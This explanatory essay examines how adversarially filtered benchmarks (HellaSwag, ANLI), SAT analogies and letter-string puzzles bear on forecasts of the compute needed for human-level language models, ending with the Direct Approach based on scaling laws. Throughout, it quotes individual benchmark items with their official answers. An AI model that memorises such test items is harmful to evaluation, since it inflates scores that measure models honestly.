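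In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT had done this. BERT still scored 74.8% when they hid the description of the scene and showed it only the four endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. It had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text, which the simple filter models had been too weak to detect.

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues therefore used better models to write the wrong endings and to filter them. They took the scenes from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and generated the wrong endings with OpenAI's original GPT. They trained BERT-Large on 80% of the questions to pick out the real ending, tested it on the other 20%, and replaced the endings it easily identified as wrong. They repeated this with a new random split each time until BERT's accuracy stopped falling.

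*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives one of the resulting questions. A woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath. The right ending is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again". In one wrong ending, she rinses the bucket with soap and blow-dries the dog's head.

This kind of filter also keeps machine-written endings that make sense. After filtering, people chose the official ending for only 60% of the video questions. Zellers and colleagues had crowd workers reject realistic wrong endings over several rounds, which raised the figure to 94%. On the finished test, a majority vote of five workers scored 95.6%, while BERT-Large scored 47.3% after training on tens of thousands of examples. An older model that was not used in the filtering scored 33.3%, compared with 59% on SWAG.

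WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, uses a variant of this method. People write the questions, and the filter discards whole questions that a model can answer from superficial word associations.

### Writing questions against a live model

ANLI uses people in place of the filter. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave each crowd worker a passage and one of three labels: definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. They asked the worker to write a claim that fit the label but that a model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's answer immediately and could revise the claim up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. A claim could enter the test set only if at least two other people agreed with the writer's label.

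In one passage, Greg fills in a survey about his living arrangements and gives "all the information he felt comfortable sharing". The worker had to write a claim that was definitely incorrect, and wrote that Greg gave *some* of the information he felt comfortable sharing. The model judged this correct. Both people who checked it agreed with the worker, since "some" normally implies "not all", but in formal logic "some" doesn't rule out "all", so a logician would agree with the model.

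After each round, Nie and colleagues added the new claims to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next group of writers to fool. In the later rounds, that model was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT-Large | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models, retrained |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | news, fiction, speeches, how-to articles, Wikipedia and others |
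| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Claims that fooled the model and passed the check | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Checkers' agreement with the writer | 86.1% | 84.6% | 83.9% |

Fooling the model became harder after the first round. Even so, untrained writers could still do it after a handful of tries.

Nie and colleagues did not measure a human score on the finished test. The closest figure is how often the checkers agreed with the writers, about 84% in round 3. The checkers' majority vote would score 100%, but only because the researchers dropped every claim on which it went against the writer. The 84% agreement is close to that on two ordinary inference datasets, SNLI (85.8%) and MNLI (85.2%), so the adversarial method did not make the labels much more doubtful. A linguist who examined 500 items from each round found only 3 to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

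At least one answer is now out of date. A round-2 passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film. The claim, written in 2019, is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old, and the official answer is "correct". A model that works out the ages from today's date will be marked wrong.

### GPT-3's scores and the missing curve

The eight GPT-3 models had 50 worked examples in the prompt for ANLI. Guessing gives 33.3%.

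| Parameters | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 32.1% | 35.7% | 35.0% |
| 350 million | 32.5% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| 760 million | 30.9% | 32.1% | 35.1% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.5% | 31.4% | 36.0% |
| 2.7 billion | 33.5% | 32.6% | 32.7% |
| 6.7 billion | 33.1% | 33.3% | 33.9% |
| 13 billion | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.5% |
| 175 billion | 36.8% | 34.0% | 40.2% |

Each round has 1,000 to 1,200 test questions, so chance alone moves a score by about 1.4 points in either direction. The smallest model beat the largest in round 2, which can only be luck. In round 3, the full model scored 40.2%, which beats guessing by about five times that margin and is almost certainly a real improvement. The improvement also depended on the examples, since the model scored 34.5% with none and 35.1% with one.

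To extend an S-curve, a forecaster needs to know its steepness and midpoint, and the ANLI scores contain almost no information about either. The last two normalised scores on round 3 are 2% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 10% for the full one. A sigmoid fitted to just these two points, with a ceiling of 100%, would reach 90% after 2.7 more OOMs of compute.

Small errors in the models' measured accuracy change that figure a lot. If the smaller model's true accuracy was 1.4 points higher and the larger one's 1.4 points lower, the same calculation gives 6.5 OOMs. If the smaller model was guessing, the curve could be arbitrarily steep and reach 90% just beyond GPT-3's scale. Sampling error alone is enough to produce this entire range, even if a sigmoid is the right shape. Nobody could have given a meaningful number of OOMs for ANLI in 2020. Finnveden's estimate of three to six OOMs for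 the benchmarks as a group depends on the other categories.

GPT-3 also scored higher on round 3 than on the other rounds, although fine-tuned models scored lowest on it. One possible reason is that GPT-3 was poor at most arithmetic, and numbers and dates mattered in 38% of the round-1 items the linguist examined but in only 10% of the round-3 items.

### What larger models scored

By 2024, developers of large models rarely reported inference scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on three Llama 3.1 models from Meta and three models from the French company Mistral. They used base models, which have had no post-training, and gave them up to about ten worked examples. Without examples, the models did badly on nearly every inference test. A single example helped a great deal, but examples beyond the first three or four added little.

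The larger models in both families did much better than the smaller ones on round 3 of ANLI, and far better than a fine-tuned BERT, but none exceeded 70%. The largest Llama model used 2.1 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, so accuracy rose by at most 14 points per OOM. At that rate, reaching the checkers' 84% would take at least one more OOM, or about 3.1 OOMs more than GPT-3. This lower bound is rough because it compares two models with different training data and prompts. The sigmoid through GPT-3's last two scores would have predicted 85% for the largest Llama model, and the slower sigmoid, which allows for sampling errors, would have predicted 52%.

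Madaan and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and tested them along the way. The 70-billion-parameter model began to improve on ANLI after 250 billion tokens, or about 10²³ FLOP. It passed the fine-tuned BERT after 500 billion tokens, using about two-thirds of GPT-3's compute, yet GPT-3 never reached BERT's level on round 3. Its training text included code and reasoning datasets, which may explain the difference. GPT-3's poor score was partly due to how OpenAI had trained it, so more compute was not the only way to raise it.

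None of these six models met the checkers' standard on ANLI. The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 may well do better, because they work through a problem in writing before they answer, whereas Madaan and colleagues had each base model choose a letter immediately.

### When people disagree about the label

Some of a model's errors on inference tests are on questions that people disagree about too. Madaan and colleagues read 40 of the largest Llama model's answers on MNLI, mostly ones marked wrong, and found some room for interpretation in every one. One passage reads "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the claim is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. Of 100 people asked, 69 thought the passage contradicted the claim and 31 thought it left the matter open. The model gave the same answer as the 31 and was marked wrong.

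Those 100 opinions come from ChaosNLI, which collected 100 labels for each of several thousand items from three inference tests. Replacing the official label with the majority opinion changes 32% of the MNLI labels in ChaosNLI and raises the largest Llama model's accuracy on them from 64.0% to 69.7%. These items are harder than MNLI as a whole, so the official labels are probably more reliable in the rest of MNLI. The larger models were nearly always right on items where nearly everyone agreed.

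A model also gives each label a probability, which Madaan and colleagues compared with the share of people who chose that label. Their distance measure is 0 when the probabilities match the shares exactly and 1 when the two have no overlap. The distance shrank as models grew and as training went on, although an earlier study of BERT-like models had found no improvement with size. But even the best model was much further from a group of people than two groups of people were from each other. A large model can therefore often pick the popular answer without being uncertain about the same questions as people. Madaan and colleagues think this matters for plans to replace human judges with a panel of models.

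ChaosNLI doesn't cover ANLI, but annotator disagreement alone is unlikely to explain the low scores on ANLI. The checkers agreed with the writers about as often as on MNLI, and the best base model still scored at least 14 points below the checkers.

### How much of the difficulty came from the filter

A question that one model gets wrong may be hard in itself, or it may only expose a weakness of that model. Similar models are likely to share the weakness, so a test built from such questions will look hard for all of them. Some of the extra compute the test seems to require then results from how the researchers chose the questions.

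ANLI's own results show how strongly selection can affect the target model. RoBERTa was better than BERT on ordinary inference, with 91% on MNLI against 86%. On the questions written to fool RoBERTa, the order was reversed:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa, the target |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.3% | 90.9–91.0% |
| ANLI round 2 | 32.6% | 19.3% |
| ANLI round 3 | 33.4% | 20.4% |

For each ANLI round, RoBERTa and BERT had trained only on the earlier rounds. RoBERTa scored well below the 33% that guessing would give, which is a sign that questions were selected because it got them wrong, since a test that was only difficult would leave it near 33%. Being the target lowered RoBERTa's score by at least 13 points relative to BERT's. BERT was not the target in these rounds and still scored no better than chance, so either the two models shared most of their weaknesses or the questions really were hard.

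HellaSwag provides a cleaner experiment, because Zellers and colleagues varied the model that filtered the questions. BERT-Large scored about 40% on WikiHow questions it had filtered itself, and 63% on those filtered by BERT-Base, which has a third as many parameters. The questions came from the same source, so most of the difference comes from the choice of filter. However, 63% is still far below the human score, and Zellers and colleagues concluded that being stronger than the filter was not enough for a model to solve the task.

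The filter can't fully explain GPT-3's results either. RTE, an older inference test, had no such filter, yet the six smallest GPT-3 models scored between 47% and 56% on it, where guessing gives 50%. The full model reached 73%. GPT-3's developers suspected a general weakness at comparing two pieces of text, which would also account for its chance-level score on WiC, a test of word meaning. Still, the full model got almost halfway from guessing to a perfect score on RTE, compared with a tenth of the way in round 3 of ANLI. The general weakness explains why the small models stayed near chance on both tests, and ANLI's filter probably explains much of why the full model improved so much less on ANLI.

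Scores from fine-tuned models are a poor guide to how hard ANLI is. RoBERTa, trained on every dataset including ANLI, scored 48.9% in round 2 and 44.4% in round 3. When Nie and colleagues trained and tested it on the claims alone, without the passages, it still scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so it was hardly using the passages. When GPT-3 came out, the best fine-tuned score in round 3 was 48.3%, 8 points above GPT-3's. Much of that lead may have come from patterns of wording that a model can learn from 163,000 examples but not from 50.

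### Why HellaSwag gave way

HellaSwag looked almost as hard at first. Zellers and colleagues plotted the accuracy of available models against the computing time each had needed, and extrapolated the trend. They estimated that, unless algorithms improved, reaching human level would take a billion hours on a fast 2019 graphics card, or more than 100,000 years. If such a card performs 10¹³ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable guess, that is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

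| Model | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 125 million parameters | 33.5% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 54.9% | 59.1% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 71.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 79.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 87.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the GPT-4 scores. GPT-4's estimated training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is within a factor of two of the 2019 extrapolation. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the trend came from a few fine-tuned models and a rough conversion between types of hardware, and GPT-4 also benefited from four years of better methods. But HellaSwag scores were rising steadily from the smallest models upward, so there was a trend to extrapolate, whereas GPT-3's ANLI scores showed no such trend. hippke had judged that GPT-3's HellaSwag scores were levelling off, yet accuracy rose by about 9 points per OOM between GPT-3 and GPT-4, slightly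 faster than between the two largest GPT-3 models.

The wrong endings in HellaSwag are also only as good as a 2018 model, the original GPT, could write. They fooled BERT because BERT could not reliably recognise nonsense written by a model from the same period. Later models write much better than the original GPT and assign low probability to its sentences. ANLI's claims don't become easier in the same way, because people wrote them and other people checked them.

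Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash inspect all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgements with people's. They found completely implausible text among the wrong endings of 85% of the questions. One ending recommends improving a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats", which a model can reject without knowing anything about cars.

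They then removed the question and left only the four endings, as Zellers and colleagues had done with SWAG. About 68% of the models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, scored about 84% with the question and 62% without it. For 50% of the questions, at least five of the ten tested models could pick the right ending from the endings alone, and for 18%, all ten could. Contamination, where a model has seen the test during training, might explain some of this, but Chizhov and colleagues attribute it mainly to flaws in the endings. Qwen still lost 22 points without the question, so HellaSwag measures some understanding of the scene as well as the ability to spot bad writing.

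The audit also found more than one correct ending in 8.0% of the questions and a wrong official answer in 1.1%. The share with more than one correct ending was highest, at 11.7%, among the video questions, which people had struggled with most before the human checks. If a perfect reader had to guess between two good endings in that 8.0%, and lost the 1.1% as well, the ceiling would be about 95%. People and GPT-4 both score roughly that already, so HellaSwag can no longer show whether a newer model is better than GPT-4 at everyday reasoning. An earlier audit of 300 questions had found errors of some kind in 36%, though many would not change the answer.

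### A new test for each model

Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve their test eventually. They proposed then making another in the same format, using the best current models to do the writing and filtering. They would call the underlying task solved only when nobody could make a new version that was easy for people but hard for models. By this standard, a high score on the old questions would not be enough to count as human level. Nie and colleagues also planned for further rounds of ANLI.

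The language researcher who debated Finnveden in 2020 thought that even GPT-3's small gain in round 3 might disappear if people wrote questions against GPT-3 itself. On this view, ANLI scores overstated GPT-3's ability, whereas the selection argument implies that they understated it. Both effects can be real, because GPT-3 may share many of RoBERTa's weaknesses and also have others that nobody had looked for.

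A test that changes with each model can't be used to estimate how much compute is needed, though. The RoBERTa models of round 3 were stronger than the BERT model of round 1, yet each scored below chance on the questions written against it. A plot of such scores against compute would show no progress. The number of tries needed to fool the model is more informative, and it rose from 3.4 to 6.4 after the first round. Nobody has a series of these counts for the eight GPT-3 models or their successors.

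Finnveden objected that enough rounds of adversarial writing would produce questions that hardly ever come up in normal use. He did not think the benchmarks of 2020 had reached that point, but he expected this to become a problem if researchers kept filtering for difficulty. The linguist's classification of ANLI supports his view of the 2020 benchmarks. More than half of the items the linguist examined required outside knowledge or everyday reasoning, such as knowing that a lamppost hit by a motorcyclist was not moving.

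## Do analogies yield to scale?

GPT-3 barely beat guessing on ANLI, but it already scored above the average college applicant on SAT analogies. The 2020 forecasts still put it far from the target on analogies, because the target was a near-perfect score rather than the average person's. Researchers later used letter and digit puzzles to test whether models can solve analogies unlike those in their training text.

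### GPT-3 and the average applicant

The SAT set has 374 questions with five options each, so random guessing gets 20% right on average. In one question, the test-taker must find the pair of words related in the same way as *audacious* and *boldness*. The answer is *sanctimonious* and *hypocrisy*, because a sanctimonious person shows hypocrisy just as an audacious person shows boldness. *Remorseful* and *misdeed* is wrong because a remorseful person regrets a misdeed.

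Brown and colleagues report that the full GPT-3 scored 53.7% zero-shot, 59.1% one-shot and 65.2% few-shot, while college applicants averaged 57%. GPT-3 needed at least one worked example to beat that average. Its few-shot score was more than 10 points above the 13-billion-parameter version's. Smaller models did not gain from examples in the same way, so part of that gap may come from the larger model making better use of the prompt.

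The 57% is an estimate, since no group of applicants took these 374 questions. *Learning Analogies and Semantic Relations* (Turney and Littman, 2005) derives it from scores on the whole verbal SAT. In 2002, the average applicant had a raw score of 36 on 78 questions, with one point for each right answer and a quarter of a point off for each wrong one. A student who answers every question and gets c right scores c − (78 − c)/4. Setting this equal to 36 gives a c of about 44, or 57%. This assumes that analogies are as hard as the other verbal questions. They may be slightly harder, so the true average may be a little lower.

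A much simpler program had already come close to this level in 2006, using statistics on how pairs of words occur together in text. *Similarity of Semantic Relations* reports that it scored 56% overall, with 61.1% on the 190 questions from official SAT tests and 51.1% on the other 184. Since a program could roughly match the average applicant without a large language model, GPT-3's lead over applicants is weak evidence of general reasoning.

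### Three curves through the same scores

Finnveden usually sets the ceiling 5% above the human score. For the SAT analogies, that would be about 60%, and GPT-3 had already scored higher than that. Instead, hippke used 100% as the target, and could not tell whether the trend was straight or levelling off.

The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model scored 55%, about the highest score that fits a gap of more than 10 points. GPT-3 used 1.13 OOMs more compute, so a straight line through the two scores rises 9 points per OOM. Besides the line and the sigmoid, one can fit a curve that levels off sooner by assuming that each OOM removes the same share of the remaining errors, here about 20%. The table shows where each curve reaches three scores, in OOMs of compute relative to GPT-3.

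| Score | Straight line | Sigmoid | Fixed share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57%, the average applicant | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 92%, or 90% after adjusting for guessing | 3.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 3.9 | never | never |

On all three curves, matching the average applicant takes about an eighth of GPT-3's compute. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to score 92% differ by a factor of about 3,000. Chance alone moves a score on 374 questions by about 2.5 points either way, which makes each estimate even less certain. The curves also hold the amount of training text fixed.

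### Puzzles made of digits and letters

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared people with text-davinci-003 on analogy puzzles. The model was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, and it got no worked examples of the puzzles.

In a letter-string puzzle, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*. Harder versions reverse the order of the second string, double its letters or put an *x* between them, and some combine several of these changes. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with an empty last cell. If the rows are 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank, the answer is 6. Webb and colleagues modelled the matrices on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known picture test of reasoning, but invented the digit version for the study, so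 the model could not have seen it before.

| Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| digit matrices | 40 students | model ahead on every type of problem |
| letter strings | 57 students | model ahead on average |
| UCLA word analogies | 57 online workers | model as good or better |
| SAT analogies | estimated average of applicants | model ahead |
| analogies between stories | 54 students | students clearly ahead |

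When both had to produce the answer themselves, the model's odds of solving a matrix were 1.88 times the students'. If the students had been right half the time, the model would have been right 65% of the time. The students varied a lot, though, and the best one solved every matrix.

Webb and colleagues also tried a classic problem about a doctor who must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The model's first answer was to inject a radiation source into the tumour. They then gave it a story about a general who sends his army towards a fortress in small groups along several roads. After the story, the model gave the intended answer, which is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions.

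The study is weak evidence about scale because it did not compare models of different sizes. "Emergent" in its title mainly means that the ability appeared without direct training on analogies. Webb and colleagues did compare several fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, and concluded from the differences that multiple factors had contributed to the ability. They expected further scaling to help with the story analogies because GPT-4 did better on them in a preliminary test. de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiments with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model with less than a third of GPT-3's parameters, and confirmed the main effects on the digit matrices. A model evidently doesn't need to be as large as GPT-3 to do well on these puzzles.

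### Altered alphabets and moved blanks

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was reproducing patterns from its training text. They gave it letter-string puzzles based on a shuffled alphabet printed in the prompt, and it did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the same idea more systematically. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with a list of symbols. The 263 people they recruited online solved 14 puzzles each. The table gives average accuracy over the normal and altered alphabets.

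| Puzzle | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| simple | 75.4% | 48.8% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| one added change | 35.8% | 33.3% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| two added changes | 31.7% | 19.4% | 13.1% | 21.9% |
| three added changes | 26.0% | 16.0% | 7.8% | 19.5% |

On the simple puzzles, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models got much worse as the alphabet changed, especially with symbols. The gap between people and models is less clear on the harder puzzles, because people did badly on those too. GPT-3's score for one added change also makes it look better than it is, because the score leaves out the symbol alphabets.

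GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3 on the simple puzzles, despite using an estimated 1.8 orders of magnitude more training compute. This is the hardest result to reconcile with a forecast based on compute, because a line through the two scores slopes slightly downwards and would never reach the human score of 75%. However, OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the newer models' extra training may explain why they did slightly worse than GPT-3 even on the original puzzles.

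They also changed the digit matrices, this time with 301 people. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or GPT-4. Moving the empty cell away from the bottom right corner lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%. GPT-4 could identify the empty cell in all nine positions when asked, so it had not misread the grid. An empty cell at the end may be easier for GPT-4 because filling it only requires continuing the text.

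GPT-4's accuracy on story analogies depended on the order of the answers. It had to choose which of two stories had the same chain of causes as a third. It was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first, but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. GPT-4's average was still higher, at 86%, so someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that it was better than people. Rewording the correct stories lowered GPT-4's score to 72% and the human score to 70%, but 18 problems are too few to show that GPT-4 is more sensitive to wording.

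Lewis and Mitchell left out word analogies like those in the SAT because they thought the way language models represent words made these easy for them. A model learns a list of numbers for each word from the contexts where it appears, and the lists often differ in similar ways for pairs of words that share a relation. If they are right, success on SAT analogies is weak evidence of how well a model can solve puzzles where the relation depends on an unfamiliar alphabet.

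### The argument about counting

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied that the shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in the shuffled alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters in a shuffled alphabet only 10.8% of the time.

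They therefore gave the puzzles to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. In a 2024 version of the paper, Webb and colleagues describe how it solved one. In the shuffled alphabet, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the solver must change *k w b f* in the same way. Without being told to use code or look at positions, GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position and found that the last letter had changed from the 15th in the shuffled alphabet to the 17th. It then moved the last letter of *k w b f* two places along, from *f* to *t*, and correctly answered *k w b t*.

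GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code, but got 21.7% right without it. The version with code got 22.5% right when told not to use it, so the improvement came from running code and not from another difference between the two systems. Reasoning in writing before answering also helped GPT-4, but it still did worse than people.

In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with code did about as well as people but solved only 58% of the puzzles, making 50 errors on 120. Of those errors, 23 followed a valid alternative to the official rule. In one puzzle, for example, *x k l y w* becomes *x y l k w*. The official rule is to sort the letters into alphabetical order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result and leads to a different answer on the next string. People made such errors at a similar rate, so anyone who doesn't share the designers' preferences would probably score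 well below 100% at best.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the counting explanation. They argued that a solver only needs to know which letter comes after *b*, not that *b* is the sixth letter of a shuffled alphabet. In their altered alphabets, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell also pointed out that turning letters into numbers makes the puzzle familiar, when the altered alphabet was meant to make it unfamiliar. Webb and colleagues accept that the code does this, but consider it rather human, since people often solve a strange problem by turning it into one they know.

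Both sides are partly right. Counting is a good explanation for puzzles that move a letter two places, because a solver has to keep track of the distance. It is much less convincing for puzzles that only require the next letter, and it can't explain why moving the blank in a digit matrix hurt GPT-4 so much. But the experiment with code shows that GPT-4 could often find the rule once it had a reliable way to handle letter order.

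### Larger models compared with children

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026), Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues gave simple letter-string puzzles to 62 adults, about 40 children aged seven to nine, and several families of models. Each puzzle came in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were secret code letters.

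| Group or model | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The newest and largest model in each family did best, so scale or newer training probably helped. But the largest Llama model, with 2.1 orders of magnitude more training compute than GPT-3, beat the children in the Latin alphabet and scored 40 points below them on the symbols. The models' instructions even included a worked example that people did not get.

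In follow-up tests, the models had no trouble in any alphabet with rules that only repeat a character, presumably because such rules don't depend on the order of the list. Being able to identify neighbouring characters was not enough for Claude 3.5 to use the order in a puzzle. It found neighbours about equally well in all three alphabets, but its score on the analogies still fell from 68% to 46%.

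Other work also found that size helps less on harder or less familiar material. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews tests in which larger models did better on story analogies, but by a smaller margin as the stories grew longer. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 became less accurate as the alphabet departed further from the normal one. One would expect this gradual decline if the model relied partly on the alphabet it had memorised.

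Claude 3 matched people on one unfamiliar format, puzzles in which the solver must turn the meanings of words into strings of characters, but two other models fell short. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), the survey that describes these results, cautions that they come from a single experimental setup.

### Compute, training or ability

Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's answer to 10 tokens, which left no room to work through a puzzle in writing. Lewis and Mitchell also used simple prompts and did not test models trained to reason at length. Both studies therefore measured how well models do when they answer immediately. People had no such limit, and Lewis and Mitchell suggest that people may do better on unfamiliar puzzles because they can reflect on their own thinking.

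Training a model to reason before answering doesn't always remove the problem. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, tested two early reasoning models on Raven-type matrices written as text. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 86.6% on the standard version. On a harder version it scored 17.0%, close to guessing, although it wrote 3.4 times as much reasoning. The harder version has longer inputs, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the solver sees. People might do much worse on it too, so the drop isn't comparable with the one on shuffled alphabets. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and later reasoning models may do better.

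The models had some ability to reason by analogy. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that language models internally represent relations in abstract form and use these representations to match up the parts of two situations. GPT-4's solutions with code are also hard to explain as recitation, because it did just as well on a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues made up to test this.

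A shortage of training compute is also a poor explanation for the failures on shuffled alphabets. GPT-4 was trained with far more compute than GPT-3 but did no better, and it reached human level once it could run code. Even with code, though, GPT-4 got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a string by skipping a letter. In those nine, it never used code to check the distance between the letters and treated them as neighbours.

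## How much compute would text that passes for a person's require?

Forecasters had no trend to extend on some benchmarks, such as ANLI. Matthew Barnett, who later worked at Epoch AI, tried to forecast human-level language models from their loss alone, without benchmarks. In 2021, he extended the trend in perplexity to a supposed human level. In 2023, he and Tamay Besiroglu asked how low the loss has to be before a reader can't tell a model's writing from a person's.

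### Extending the trend in perplexity

For the 2021 forecast, Barnett took record results from Papers With Code, a website that collected benchmark scores. He kept the word-prediction benchmarks with at least five record-setting papers and at least one result from 2020 or later, and fitted a straight line to each benchmark's results over time. He then calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character, the low end of Shannon's estimate. The median date was June 2022 and the average was December 2024, but one benchmark's line did not reach the target until 2034. Moving the target between 0.4 and 0.8 changed the dates by a few years at most. Barnett concluded that human-level language models would probably arrive within a decade or two, unless the trends soon broke down.

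This forecast gives a date but no amount of compute, because each line mixes larger models with better methods and, in many recent results, extra training data. The human level was also doubtful. To support Shannon's figure, Barnett cited the perplexity of 12 per word that Shlegeris and colleagues later traced to sentence ratings. Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) derived it in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance*. They gave 24 language models the first eight words of 400 newspaper sentences, and each model completed them by always adding the most probable word. On a crowdsourcing site, 288 people rated the results and the original sentences on a scale from "clearly human" to "clearly unhuman". The originals got about eight "clearly human" verdicts for every "clearly unhuman" one, while the best model, with a perplexity of 33.6, got 3.5. A curve fitted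 to all 24 models, when extended, reached the originals' rating at a perplexity of 12.

The results are scattered at the low-perplexity end of the curve, which matters most. One model with a perplexity of 35.9, nearly as low as the best, got only 1.5 "clearly human" verdicts for every "clearly unhuman" one. Shen and colleagues call their study preliminary.

### People as predictors and people as authors

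The figure of 12 estimates how well a model has to predict before its own sentences pass for a journalist's. This is a far higher standard than predicting as well as people do. Even very small models predict better than people in the guessing game on web pages.

Writing text that passes for a person's is a much stricter standard than predicting text as well as a person does. The lowest loss any model can reach on a text is the text's entropy, the uncertainty left for a reader who knows exactly how likely the author was to choose each next word. A model that reached this loss would write every continuation exactly as often as people do, so nobody could tell its text from theirs. People fall far short of this level when they predict text, because they don't know these probabilities even for their own writing.

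Shannon's 0.6 bits was an estimate of this entropy, so Barnett had already used the stricter standard in 2021. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, he admits that he had not addressed a problem with it. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, the loss approaches the entropy but never reaches it, so human level would take infinite compute. He needed to know how close to the entropy the loss must get to count as human level.

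### How long a judge needs

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) estimate this compute using a method known as the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text one token at a time, knowing only that a person and a model are equally likely to have written it. The more the judge has to read before reaching a confident verdict, the better the model imitates a person.

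The reading time depends on how far the model's loss is above the entropy. If p is the probability that a person writes a given token and q is the probability the model gives it, then

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The left side is the model's loss on human text, and H(p) is that text's entropy. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(p/q) over human text. It is zero only if the model's probabilities match people's exactly.

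An ideal judge knows both p and q. If a person would write the next word with a probability of 3% and the model with a probability of 2%, seeing that word multiplies the odds in favour of a person by 1.5. Other words will point the other way, but on average the logarithm of the odds moves towards the truth by D per token. A judge who stops when the odds reach r to 1 therefore needs about

n ≈ ln r / (L − E)

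tokens, where L is the model's loss and E is the entropy. For odds of 10 to 1, ln r is 2.3. If the model's loss is 0.1 above the entropy, the judge needs about 23 tokens, and halving that gap doubles the length. The full derivation also allows for judges who stop at the wrong verdict, which shortens the expected length by about a fifth at 90% confidence.

Real judges don't know the exact probabilities, so they need more text. Barnett and Besiroglu represent this with a slowdown factor, s:

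n ≈ s × ln r / (L − E)

A judge with a slowdown of 10 might update only a tenth as much as the evidence warrants, or might notice only a tenth of the clues. Either way, the judge needs ten times as much text on average.

### From length to compute

The next step is to find the compute that brings the loss close enough to the entropy. Hoffmann's scaling law for a model with N parameters and D training tokens is

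L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E, the loss that no amount of scaling removes, stands in for the entropy of the text. The fitted value is 1.69 per token. The exponents α and β are 0.34 and 0.28. Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, divides the compute between parameters and text in the best way and gets

L − E = 1070 / C^0.154

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The exponent is αβ/(α + β). The figure of 1070 implies that A is about 406, whereas Epoch AI prints 306 in its description of the forecast, probably by mistake. The lower value would cut the compute estimates by slightly more than half, which matters little here.

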